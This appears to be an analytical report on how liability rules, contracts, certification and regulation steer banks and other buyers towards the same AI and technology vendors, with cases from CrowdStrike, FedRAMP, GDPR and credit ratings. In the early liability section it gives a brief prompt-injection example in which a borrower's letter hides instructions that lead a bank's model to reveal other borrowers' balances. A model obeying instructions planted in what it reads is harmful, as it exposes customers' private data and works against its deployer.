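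In 2019, an intruder exploited a badly configured firewall and took data on about 100 million people that the bank Capital One stored with Amazon. Capital One was responsible for configuring the firewall, and the next year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, fined it $80 million.

The division of responsibility is less settled for AI. The Security Boulevard piece is an opinion article from a security company with an interest in the subject. The company's researchers reported flaws in several AI tools, and the vendors almost always replied that the problem was not theirs. Vendors accepted responsibility for the model itself but not for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Suppose a borrower sends the bank a letter containing hidden instructions to reveal other borrowers' balances, and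 the model follows them. The model provider could reply that the bank chose to feed the letter to the model and gave it access to the accounts. Until contracts assign liability for such losses, the bank has to plan to bear them.

### What the law leaves with the deployer

A contract can settle how a buyer and its provider split the cost of a claim, but it cannot stop a customer or regulator from taking action against the buyer. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that customers could claim the discount after their trip. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest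 and fees. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but it applied the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for the information on its website.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the vendor itself may be liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, was rejected every time, and alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated the rejection of applicants to it. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

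If that theory succeeds, a vendor's liability cap will not protect it from claims by job applicants, who never signed the contract. The benefit to employers would be limited, because they remain liable under the same discrimination laws and the vendor may have a contractual right to recover its losses from them.

British banks cannot pass their regulatory duties to a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act likewise leaves financial firms fully responsible for compliance when they buy technology services, and American bank regulators take the same position.

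The EU AI Act places duties on deployers themselves, and these are heaviest for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, also takes on the provider's heavier duties.

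These high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A model that drafts letters to borrowers is probably not high-risk, but one that decides who can borrow would be.

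The new EU Product Liability Directive shifts some liability towards providers. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and can also claim from the maker of a defective component, which could be a model developer. No contract can limit the injured person's right to claim. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it is due to apply to products that reach the market after that date.

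However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to non-business property or loss of non-business data. The company that lost $5 million on a misread contract could not claim, and neither could a borrower whose only loss was financial. A company that sells a product with a model inside it would count as the manufacturer, so the directive increases some deployers' liability.

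### Open-weight models

On paper, a buyer gets much less legal protection with an open-weight model. DeepSeek R1's MIT licence and Alibaba Qwen-3's Apache 2.0 licence both disclaim warranties and offer no indemnity (Legaltech News, *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models*). A company that runs an open-weight model, as many American firms now do with Chinese ones, pays for its own defence if a publisher sues over an output. It also takes on the security work that a hosted provider would otherwise do.

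Cooley warns that such a company may also have no protection against harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs, but the five large providers' standard terms give customers almost none either. In the misread-contract example, a company with an open-weight model bears the whole $5 million loss, and the large provider's customer bears at least $4.8 million. The open-weight user may have saved more in fees than the difference, which is at most $200,000.

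A deployer can sometimes get an indemnity by paying someone else to run the model. Anyone can download IBM's Granite models, and IBM offers an uncapped intellectual property indemnity for their output when customers use them on its platform. The models are the same either way, so customers on the platform are paying for the indemnity as well as the computing.

Most hosted open-weight models come with less indemnity coverage than a provider's own models. Amazon's output indemnity does not cover other developers' models on Bedrock, and Google's list of indemnified foundation models includes only its own. A company that moves from its own servers to a large cloud may gain support and security controls, but the provider's copyright indemnity may not cover the model it uses.

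### What a promise to pay is worth

A small vendor could try to win business by promising more than the large providers do. The debt-collection company in the bank's case might agree to cover every loss its letters cause. The value of that promise depends on the vendor's assets.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the vendor has $3 million in assets and one customer loses $5 million. The customer recovers at most $3 million. If the same fault costs ten customers $5 million each, each receives $300,000, not much more than the $200,000 that a large provider's cap would allow. Faults in a shared model would often hit many customers at once. A large provider could pay all ten claims in full, but its standard contract does not require it to.

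*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) assumes that AI makes work cheap to produce but that the work is still expensive for people to check. In its model, each deployer decides how much to spend on checking, and better checking by one makes checking easier for everyone. A deployer adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the benefit to society multiplied by ϑ, the fraction of the harm that the deployer bears. It checks as much as society would want if ϑ is 1, and its effort falls towards zero as ϑ does.

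The same reasoning can apply to a provider, although the model does not use it that way. In the example, the provider bears at most $200,000 of a $5 million loss, so its ϑ is no more than 4%. The contract gives it very little reason to be careful, although it also has its reputation to protect.

Catalini and colleagues argue that governments can raise ϑ through strict liability (liability without proof of fault) or compulsory insurance. Software companies would then compete on how well they can insure the results of their products, which the paper calls liability-as-a-service. To do this profitably, a company needs enough capital to pay for failures and enough reliable data to check the work cheaply. The best checkers might then be concentrated in a few firms with the "balance sheets to bond the risk", leaving other companies to sell AI without guarantees.

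This is the clearest way that legal liability, as opposed to blame, could concentrate the market, but the prediction is theoretical and the market mostly does not exist yet. The copyright indemnities are consistent with it, since only a rich company can credibly offer unlimited cover, but the same companies have so far declined to guarantee that their models' answers are right. Catalini and colleagues also argue that open-weight models could work against concentration, because outsiders can examine them, which makes them easier to check.

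Small vendors have a further problem, because they often build on someone else's model. According to Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, they may accept responsibility for errors in their own software but disclaim errors by the underlying model. The customer's right to audit the vendor often doesn't extend to the model's developer either. If the bank bought from the debt-collection company, it might find that the company's promise didn't cover the model that had miscalculated the debts.

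### Insurance

An insurer can pay claims that a vendor with little money could not, or cover the deployer directly, so insurance could weaken the advantage of a large balance sheet. In 2026 the supply of this cover is growing in some parts of the market and shrinking in others.

Some insurers are excluding AI risk from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use, issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies, available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. These clauses apply whichever provider the deployer uses, so choosing a large one doesn't restore the cover.

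Other insurers now sell AI cover separately. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that can pay when a system performs much worse than it did in testing. Insurers must assess a system before pricing such a policy, which may favour widely used models with long records. Google Cloud has also arranged for Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to offer its customers insurance that explicitly covers AI they run on Google's services. But a small vendor with a $10 million policy can more credibly promise to compensate a buyer than one with $3 million in assets and no insurance.

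Insurance cannot cover everything the deployer owes. The FCA, for example, does not allow firms to insure themselves against its fines.

### Where the transfer is real

A business that sells text, images or code does shed liability by using a large provider. An advertising agency, for example, could face a copyright claim over any campaign. The large providers promise to cover such claims without a cap, which few small vendors could afford to match. If the agency keeps the filters on and its records in order, it has a sound legal reason to prefer a large provider.

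The bank has much less to gain, because nobody is likely to sue it for copyright infringement over a letter about missed payments. Its exposure is to borrowers, the FCA and the cost of correcting thousands of accounts. Under standard terms, nearly all of that exposure stays with the bank whether it buys from a large provider or runs an open-weight model. The debt-collection company could be the best of the three choices for limiting liability if it accepted a higher liability cap, did not disclaim liability for the underlying model's errors and had insurance to pay for them.

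Contract terms therefore seem to explain little of the concentration among banks, because the large providers do not take on banks' main risks. Buyers may still believe they have shed more liability than they have. Most firms in the latest British survey relied on vendor assurance and contracts for third-party AI. A bank's lawyer may approve a well-known provider because it offers an indemnity, even though the indemnity covers copyright and leaves the bank exposed on the debts.

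## How do regulation and compliance checks steer buyers to the same providers?

Contracts leave most of a bank's risks with the bank, so it has to show its supervisors that it manages them. Supervisors seldom tell a bank which product to buy, but their general rules can still lead many banks to the same one. Each bank has to prove that it has met a rule, and the easiest way is often to use a document that a large vendor has already written.

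### From a general rule to one product

Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software and used to work at the payments company Stripe, described this chain for American banks in *Why the CrowdStrike bug hit banks hard*. The product was Falcon, from the security company CrowdStrike. Falcon provides endpoint monitoring, which means it runs on all of a customer's computers and alerts a central team to signs of attack.

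The chain began with a handbook from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, the body through which American bank regulators share standards for inspecting banks. Its section on malware (hostile software) lists twelve kinds of defence for managers to consider, including blocking unapproved programs and educating users. The section does not name any products or require any of the twelve.

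An examiner then asks the bank how it handles malware. The examiner is rarely a software specialist and may be checking the bank's capital later the same week. To have an answer ready, the bank carries out a risk analysis, or more often pays consultants to do it. A junior consultant adds the bank's name and logo to the consulting firm's standard template, which follows the handbook closely so that the examiner will have few further questions. The finished analysis lists things to buy, including endpoint monitoring.

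CrowdStrike's sales staff could supply a document showing which objectives and controls in a bank's risk assessment Falcon would satisfy, so the bank could answer the examiner by buying Falcon and copying the document's wording.

A bank with a different defence would have had to write its own explanation and persuade an examiner who might never have seen one like it. In practice, banks therefore use only the few of the twelve methods that come with paperwork. Consultants reuse their templates, so one bank after another buys the same product. Credit ratings once played a similar role in financial rules, as ready-made proof that a bond was safe.

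The same could happen to the bank that wants a model to write to borrowers. If a supervisor asks how the bank knows the letters state the right balance, the bank could attach a large provider's standard paper on testing and oversight to its answer. The debt-collection company may have better test results but no such paper. The compliance officer would have a reason to prefer the large provider even if no manager feared blame and no contract shifted liability.

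### The outage of 19 July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a small, faulty configuration file meant to change what its Falcon security software scanned for. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. Windows computers that received the file crashed each time they started up.

Microsoft estimated that the failure disabled 8.5 million machines, according to *Consequences of Compliance* (Nolan, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX. The failure disrupted airlines, hospitals, payment systems and emergency phone services. Parametrix, which models technology outages for insurers, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had $5.4 billion in direct losses, and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. The estimate leaves out smaller companies and public services.

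Laura Nolan, a software reliability engineer, criticised CrowdStrike for sending the file to every customer at once without letting them delay it. An error this severe usually shows within minutes, so a short trial on a small share of machines would probably have caught it. Repairs took longer because many of the people making them could not use their own computers.

Several of the largest American banks were affected, and McKenzie understood that one of them had idled its tellers nationwide. He tried and failed to withdraw a large sum in cash from three institutions in Chicago. Most banks were back to normal by the following Monday.

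Compliance affected how far the damage spread as well as which product banks bought. Banks employ people to find computers without endpoint monitoring and install it, partly because regulators expect full coverage. In *Understanding What We Have Wrought*, slides for a talk at the Bank of England, McKenzie (2025) called the outage a near miss because the banks had not finished installing Falcon. A bank that had completed its compliance plan would have lost more machines than one that had fallen behind.

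### How far the case goes

McKenzie says it would be an overstatement to say that the American government ordered banks to install CrowdStrike's Falcon. Other vendors' products would also have satisfied examiners. CrowdStrike won much of this business because its sales staff pursued government and closely regulated industries and wrote the documents those buyers needed.

This account also comes from a single informed observer. McKenzie doesn't count the banks that bought Falcon because of an examiner, or compare them with similar companies that had no examiner. McKenzie accepts that banks had real security reasons to buy endpoint monitoring. Airlines and hospitals, which answer to different regulators, bought Falcon too. They may have faced similar checks or just thought it was a good product.

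From the engineering side, Nolan similarly argued that the burden of certification had created a captive market for CrowdStrike and a few competitors. Nolan also thinks such purchases can crowd out better security, such as dividing a network into separate zones or giving each employee access only to what the job requires. It is much harder for an organisation to prove to a regulator that it has done these things well than to show a receipt for a product the regulator already knows.

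Nolan's article is an opinion piece, and two engineers' accounts of the same outage cannot establish how often this happens. But both engineers agree that compliance narrows the field to several vendors with the right documents. Price, quality, an energetic sales team or another factor then determines which of those vendors leads.

### What a certificate costs

Some buyers rely on a formal certificate instead of an examiner's questions. For cloud services, the American government uses the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011. Before that, each agency vetted cloud services for itself. FedRAMP lets agencies reuse one review and lists the services in a public Marketplace.

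The review costs a vendor roughly the same however many customers it has. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected figures from 13 cloud providers. Their first approvals cost between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, and $12.4 million in total, according to Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024). At the average of about $950,000, a vendor with 500 government customers could recover the cost by charging each of them $1,900, while a vendor with five would need $190,000 from each.

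These figures are rough. GAO found that cost estimates ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because agencies and providers calculated them differently, and that data on actual costs were limited.

Slow approval also favoured large companies. Before the recent reforms, final approval took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025), and the programme approved little more than 350 services in 13 years. Microsoft can wait that long for a sale, but a young company may run out of money. A vendor also usually needed an agency to sponsor its application, and agencies have more reason to do that work for a product they already plan to use.

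Some federal agencies have used cloud services without FedRAMP approval, although the White House budget office requires it. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that nine agencies told GAO they were doing so, even though the 24 largest agencies increased their authorisations by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023.

### Borrowing a large cloud's certificate

A small software company can avoid part of the cost by running its product on a cloud that already has approval. It then *inherits* some of the cloud's controls. The cloud company has already shown that it guards its buildings and maintains its machines, so the software company has to prove only the rest. If a review covers 300 controls and an approved cloud accounts for 200 of them, the software company has to document 100. On a cloud without approval, it would have to document all 300.

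Inheritance makes it easier for small AI companies to sell to regulated buyers, but it also gives them a strong reason to rent from a large cloud provider. It could therefore make the market for applications less concentrated while making the cloud market more so. For example, a hundred new companies could win certificates and all run on the same three clouds.

Large clouds also gain when they resell other companies' models. A bank that has already vetted Amazon can use a small developer's model through its existing Amazon account, which takes much less work than taking on a new supplier. The small developer gets a customer it might never have reached alone, and the bank becomes more dependent on Amazon.

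### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 FedRAMP launched a faster process called 20x, in which vendors supply measurable evidence, much of it produced automatically, instead of long written descriptions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, estimated that approval under 20x took about five weeks, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). Approvals by the older route also sped up. FedRAMP completed 49 in fiscal year 2024, and GSA (2025) counted 114 in fiscal year 2025 by July.

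FedRAMP gave AI services priority. It published criteria for prioritising them in August 2025 and added ChatGPT the next month (FedRAMP, 2026). Its second 20x pilot was open mainly to such services and to vendors that had passed the first pilot. The second pilot drew 14 qualifying submissions, and the first approvals came on 6 March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

FedRAMP also set out to drop the agency sponsor requirement and proposed a temporary entry-level route for companies that had already passed a common private audit such as SOC 2 Type II, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. By November the Marketplace listed 557 certified services, 37 of them through 20x. FedRAMP's director wants thousands, MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*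 reported.

The FedRAMP Marketplace had also added 72 products in the previous 30 days, including products from Perplexity and Replit, AI companies much smaller than OpenAI or Google. Their arrival once the process became quicker and cheaper suggests that the old process kept some small vendors out. But the number of certified services doesn't show what agencies buy. If agencies keep spending most of their money with the same few companies, certification was not the main reason for concentration.

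Cheaper approval may also mean a weaker check. ProPublica reported that, after staff cuts, FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. People who had worked for the programme described it as little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that FedRAMP had strengthened its oversight, but said the programme's role was to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service was secure enough. Many agencies lack the staff to make that judgement.

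### A certificate for a product already in use

ProPublica focused on GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. In early 2020 the Justice Department approved it under a rule that let agencies do their own reviews, and began using it. The Marketplace then listed it as under review. The listing was valuable advertising, and other agencies and defence contractors adopted GCC High.

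FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but that Microsoft never provided enough detail. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work. Justice officials then argued for Microsoft in a meeting with FedRAMP. ProPublica noted that the department could not easily stop using the product, and that its chief information officer could have been blamed if hackers had breached a service that FedRAMP had not approved.

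A new team restarted the review in 2024 and examined only two of the many services in GCC High. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP approved the product anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that refusing approval would affect several agencies already using the product.

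Microsoft disputes parts of this account, saying that it supplied comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that the product meets federal requirements. Conditional approvals were also not unusual, and the Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centres.

Here, wide use came first and helped to secure the certificate, so the certificate cannot have caused the early sales, although the expectation of one may have encouraged them. A small vendor could not have argued for a certificate on the same grounds, because a refusal would have inconvenienced hardly anyone.

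The outside assessors were not fully independent either, since the vendor chooses and pays them. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. One of the firms, Kratos, denied that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and the other did not answer ProPublica's questions.

### How visible compliance can coexist with weak protection

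Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a model of how a vendor can meet every visible requirement and still do little to prevent harm. It has a vendor, a deployer and a regulator whose rules are fixed in advance. Events happen in this order:

1. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit, and how much to spend on *mitigation*, which reduces the chance of harm.
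2. The deployer sees both choices and decides whether to adopt the system. If it adopts, it chooses how closely to monitor it.
3. Harm either happens or does not. If it happens and there is usable evidence, the regulator can penalise the vendor and the deployer can recover part of its loss.

The deployer adopts the system only if its auditability reaches a set minimum, such as the level a certificate requires. The vendor provides exactly that minimum, because more auditability would cost money and make a penalty more likely.

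In the numerical example, the chance of usable evidence is 1 − exp(−(t + m)), where t is auditability and m is monitoring. Evidence is less useful to a deployer that cannot easily switch vendors, so the model divides the share of its loss the deployer could recover by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. A locked-in deployer therefore monitors less. The vendor is then less likely to face a penalty and spends less on mitigation.

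Burnat and Davidson call it *proxy compliance* when the vendor only meets the floor and mitigation is below the level best for society. Without independent audits, this happens if the floor alone produces too little enforcement and switching costs are high enough.

The example starts with a 60% chance of harm before any mitigation and a floor of 0.2. The best outcome for society is to eliminate the harm.

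| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit strength | Monitoring | Mitigation | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to leave, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier to leave, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to leave, strong independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

In the example, an audit strength of 0.42 would be enough to eliminate the harm at any switching cost, because the evidence would no longer depend on the vendor or the deployer.

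Raising the floor from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first setting also reduces harm. The same equations then give a remaining chance of harm of about 19%, which is lower than when leaving is made easier. Certification therefore reduces harm in this model, provided that the required documents make failures easier to detect. The GCC High reviewers complained that Microsoft's documents did not do this.

Burnat and Davidson's model uses illustrative numbers, covers a single period, and leaves out the vendor's long-term reputation. Because it has only one vendor, it cannot show that compliance concentrates a market. It also assumes that the deployer buys on the basis of the certificate, even though the deployer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done. McKenzie's account of examiners and consultants suggests one reason a real buyer might do this. The model may be most useful for judging what happens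 after a sector has converged on a provider. If buyers cannot easily leave, the certificates they rely on may be weak evidence of how hard the provider is still working to prevent harm.

### What happened to web vendors after the GDPR

The best measurements of how regulation affects concentration come from the market for website services rather than AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became enforceable on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how websites changed which outside companies they used for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services.

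They took the 2,000 most visited websites in each EU country, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide, and successfully scanned 27,303 of them. A program opened each home page as if the visitor were in France and recorded which companies' servers the page contacted. It ran 14 times, starting just before the deadline and ending in December.

Websites used an average of 14.5 vendors before the deadline and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15%. Over the same week, concentration rose by 17%, from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares, and it reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. In advertising, where regulators had been most critical, websites cut vendors by 24% and the index rose by 25%.

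Google and Facebook account for the overall rise in the index, which would have fallen by 6% without them. Both lost websites, but smaller vendors lost proportionally more. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google.

The effect was mostly short-lived. By the end of 2018 the number of vendors per site had recovered and overall concentration was less than 1% above its starting point, although advertising remained about 6% more concentrated. Websites had restored only a third of the links they had cut, so much of the recovery came from links to other vendors. The researchers trust the first week's figures most, because they had no comparison group unaffected by the law and the use of web vendors had already been growing. They also found fewer vendors and higher concentration around two later events, a new industry consent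 standard in 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in 2021. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in *Management Science*, gives the same main results.

It is less clear why websites favoured large vendors. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without consent tools, which counts against the theory that websites chose large vendors because visitors would more readily consent to share data with familiar companies. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have offered better products or better compliance. They also speculate that using a major vendor may shift regulators' attention from the website to the vendor. That would be liability avoidance, but they cannot distinguish it from a preference for quality in their data.

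The GDPR result may not carry over to AI. A website could drop one of its fourteen vendors by deleting a few lines of code, whereas a bank may have only one or two model providers and build its work around them. A new rule would probably change a bank's choices more slowly, but the change might last longer. The GDPR also gave websites a reason to use fewer vendors, because each one that received personal data added risk. An examiner worried about a bank's dependence on one AI provider might prefer the bank to add another.

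Regulators also fined no one in this industry over these practices until the end of 2020, and this weak enforcement may explain part of the rebound. Banks face regular supervision, so they could not assume that regulators' attention would fade. The web vendor market also started with a very low concentration index, whereas cloud services, where three companies dominate, have much less room to become more concentrated.

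### When regulation slows buyers down

Regulation can also lead organisations to buy less AI, or buy it later, whichever provider they choose. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers about what was holding back their use of AI. Participants reported that their risk and compliance teams remained cautious, partly because they lacked AI expertise and partly because they wanted to be able to demonstrate full compliance (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Legally required assessments of data protection risks slowed some projects. International firms also had to satisfy different rules in Britain, the EU and the United States, which raised costs and stopped them from using the same system everywhere.

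Most participants nevertheless supported the British approach of setting broad principles and did not yet want detailed rules for AI. As McKenzie's account shows, broad principles leave room for consultants and vendors to supply the detail.

Cautious buyers may not favour the leading AI providers. Banks have traditionally approved a model by establishing how its inputs produce its outputs, but participants said this was becoming unworkable for complex AI. Until supervisors and banks settle on another method, such as testing the whole system and monitoring its results, a strict compliance team might prefer a simple model that the bank built itself. Once the new method is routine and a large provider has written the documents for it, the same team might favour that provider.

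Participants also said that some AI vendors did not know what regulated firms required, which slowed negotiations. Several suggested the Bank could bring financial and technology companies together to agree on minimum standards for AI providers. Common standards would let the debt-collection company prepare one set of documents instead of a new set for each bank. They would also give consultants a new template. If the large providers helped write the standards, buying from those providers might be the easiest way to meet them.

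## When has liability avoidance concentrated a market, and when has it dispersed one?

Organisations have been buying AI on a large scale for only a few years, too short a time to show what happens when a government changes the rules that influence their purchases. Some older markets have been through such changes. American rules encouraged investors to rely on credit ratings and on advice about shareholder votes, and two or three firms came to supply nearly all of each service. In hazardous manufacturing, liability seems to have moved work towards small firms instead.

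### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Grades from AAA down to BBB (Baa at Moody's) are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative. A 1936 rule from the Comptroller of the Currency barred American banks from holding speculative bonds, according to Carrier Management (2013).

In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied a similar idea to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers. It amended the rule on how much capital they must hold against losses on their holdings, favouring bonds that "nationally recognized" agencies had graded as safe. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), an archival history, describes a vigorous debate among SEC officials over whether to endorse agencies that charged the companies whose bonds they graded. Some staff privately doubted the grades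 and wanted to use market prices instead, but they lost the argument. In March 1976 an SEC letter made clear that the recognised agencies were Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

Critics call this a regulatory licence. An agency that holds one can sell borrowers access to investors whom the rules restrict, even if it rates credit poorly. In Senate testimony, the economist Lawrence White said that regulators, by relying on the agencies' judgements, had given them "the force of law", and that the recognised category later became a barrier to new agencies. The category had only three members at the end of 2000.

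But the 1975 rule cannot have created the leading agencies' dominance, because they were already dominant around 1970. Moody's and S&P both rated 60% of bonds by value, Moody's alone rated another 35%, and S&P alone rated the remaining 5%. The 1936 rule might explain this dominance, but Flandreau and Sławatyniec (2013), in *Understanding rating addiction*, argue that American courts were using ratings as a norm of prudence long before the 1930s. A trustee who had lost a client's money on a bond could presumably cite its rating as evidence of care. If so, liability avoidance in the strict sense was helping the agencies before regulation did.

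Official recognition may have made the ratings worse. According to *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, companies first rated Baa after the 1975 change were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade than companies first rated Baa before it. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but an agency that investors have to use has less to lose by rating companies too generously.

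The harm became clear in 2008. The credit rating agencies had given top grades to bonds backed by risky home loans, and investors around the world had bought the bonds because of those grades. The official American inquiry called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown."

### After Congress removed the references

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian 2016) describes how regulators wrote their own definitions of creditworthiness, mandated the use of models, or hired other third parties to set standards. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings* (Partnoy 2017) found that some references remained and that institutions still relied on ratings mechanically.

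The shares also moved slowly. The 2012 figure in the table comes from Carrier Management, and the others come from the SEC staff's annual report on the agencies (SEC, 2025).

| Ratings outstanding | Combined share of Moody's, S&P and Fitch |
|---|---|
| All ratings, end of 2007 | 98.8% |
| All ratings, end of 2012 | 96.5% |
| All ratings, end of 2023 | 94.2% |
| All except government bonds, end of 2023 | 78.6% |
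| Insurance companies only, end of 2023 | 58.6% |

Government bonds make up 77% of all ratings, so they largely determine the headline share. The three agencies also took 92% of the industry's revenue in 2023, down from 94% in 2020. In Britain they had 92% of the market in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

Private contracts help explain why so little changed. The SEC staff note that the guidelines of mutual funds, pension plans and endowments commonly require ratings from specified agencies, and have historically named the big three. Some bond indices admit only bonds rated by particular agencies, so a fund that tracks one has no reason to buy other bonds. CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, accepts only the big three in several of its investment programmes, according to Open Banker, an opinion newsletter. The changes Congress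 had ordered applied to federal rules, not to these documents. A pension official who added a fourth agency to the list would gain little and might have to explain the choice if a bond it had rated defaulted.

Smaller agencies have done much better with private ratings, which go only to the borrower or a few investors. American insurers use them to work out how much capital to hold against an investment, and small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of them. The insurers may value those agencies' knowledge of private loans, or may get higher ratings from them. Either way, they need a rating that their regulator accepts, and several small agencies can supply one.

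New entrants still need permission for each type of bond. Egan-Jones, a small agency registered to rate companies, banks and insurers, asked to rate government and asset-backed bonds as well. Egan-Jones (2026) announced that the SEC declined the request in August 2026, but the firm expects to resolve the SEC's concerns.

### Proxy advisers

Shareholders vote on directors, executive pay, mergers and other proposals. An investment fund votes on behalf of its savers, usually by proxy (without attending the meeting). A fund that owns shares in 2,000 companies, each with ten items on the ballot, makes 20,000 decisions a year. A proxy adviser recommends how to vote on each item and can also cast the votes.

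Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traced the growth of the proxy advice business to a 1988 Department of Labor letter that treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to savers. In 2003 the SEC required investment advisers who vote clients' shares to have policies for voting in the clients' best interests. A firm could have a conflict of interest if, for example, it managed a company's pension plan and also voted on that company's executive pay. In 2004, SEC staff wrote two letters indicating that a firm could deal with such conflicts by following an independent third party's recommendations.

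The letters concerned conflicts of interest, but funds also came to rely on proxy advisers for ordinary votes. Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, said the agency's past actions may have led funds to see proxy advice as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor", and that using it was also the cheapest way to vote every share. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of the market, according to the presidential order quoted in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Proxy Advisory Firms* (2025).

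The SEC staff had addressed one of the 2004 letters to Egan-Jones, which also sells proxy advice. A fund could therefore have claimed the same protection by following Egan-Jones as by following ISS, but Egan-Jones stayed small. The letters increased demand for independent advice but did not determine who would supply it. ISS had been in the business since 1985 and could spread the cost of studying a company over many clients.

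### How closely funds follow the advice

Funds often vote as ISS recommends, but some of that agreement would occur anyway, because funds and ISS can independently object to the same director. *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) tried to separate ISS's influence from this independent agreement in director elections, and estimated that an ISS recommendation shifted 6% to 10% of the votes.

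Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, found a larger effect on votes about executive pay. ISS looked more closely at companies whose share returns fell below a cutoff, so companies just above and just below it were similar except in their chance of a negative recommendation. A negative recommendation cut support for the pay plan by about 25 percentage points. This comparison is the more convincing of the two, but it covers only one kind of vote in 2010 and 2011.

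Iliev and Lowry (2015), in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, found that more than a quarter of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS, while others gave its advice little weight. Funds with more to gain from doing their own research relied on ISS less. A fund avoiding liability would follow ISS regardless of what it could gain from research, so this pattern suggests that cost explains at least part of the reliance.

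### Removing the safe harbour, then the duty

SEC staff withdrew both letters in 2018. Seven years later the two firms still had more than 90% of the market, which suggests that the letters were no longer keeping it concentrated. Funds still believed they had to vote every share, and a fund that dropped its adviser would have had to do the work itself.

The pressure increased in 2025. Glass Lewis announced that it would replace its standard voting policy with policies tailored to each client and would register with the SEC as an investment adviser, as ISS had done, according to Skadden's *White House Executive Order Aims To Restrict the Influence of Proxy Advisory* (2025). In December President Trump ordered regulators to scrutinise both firms.

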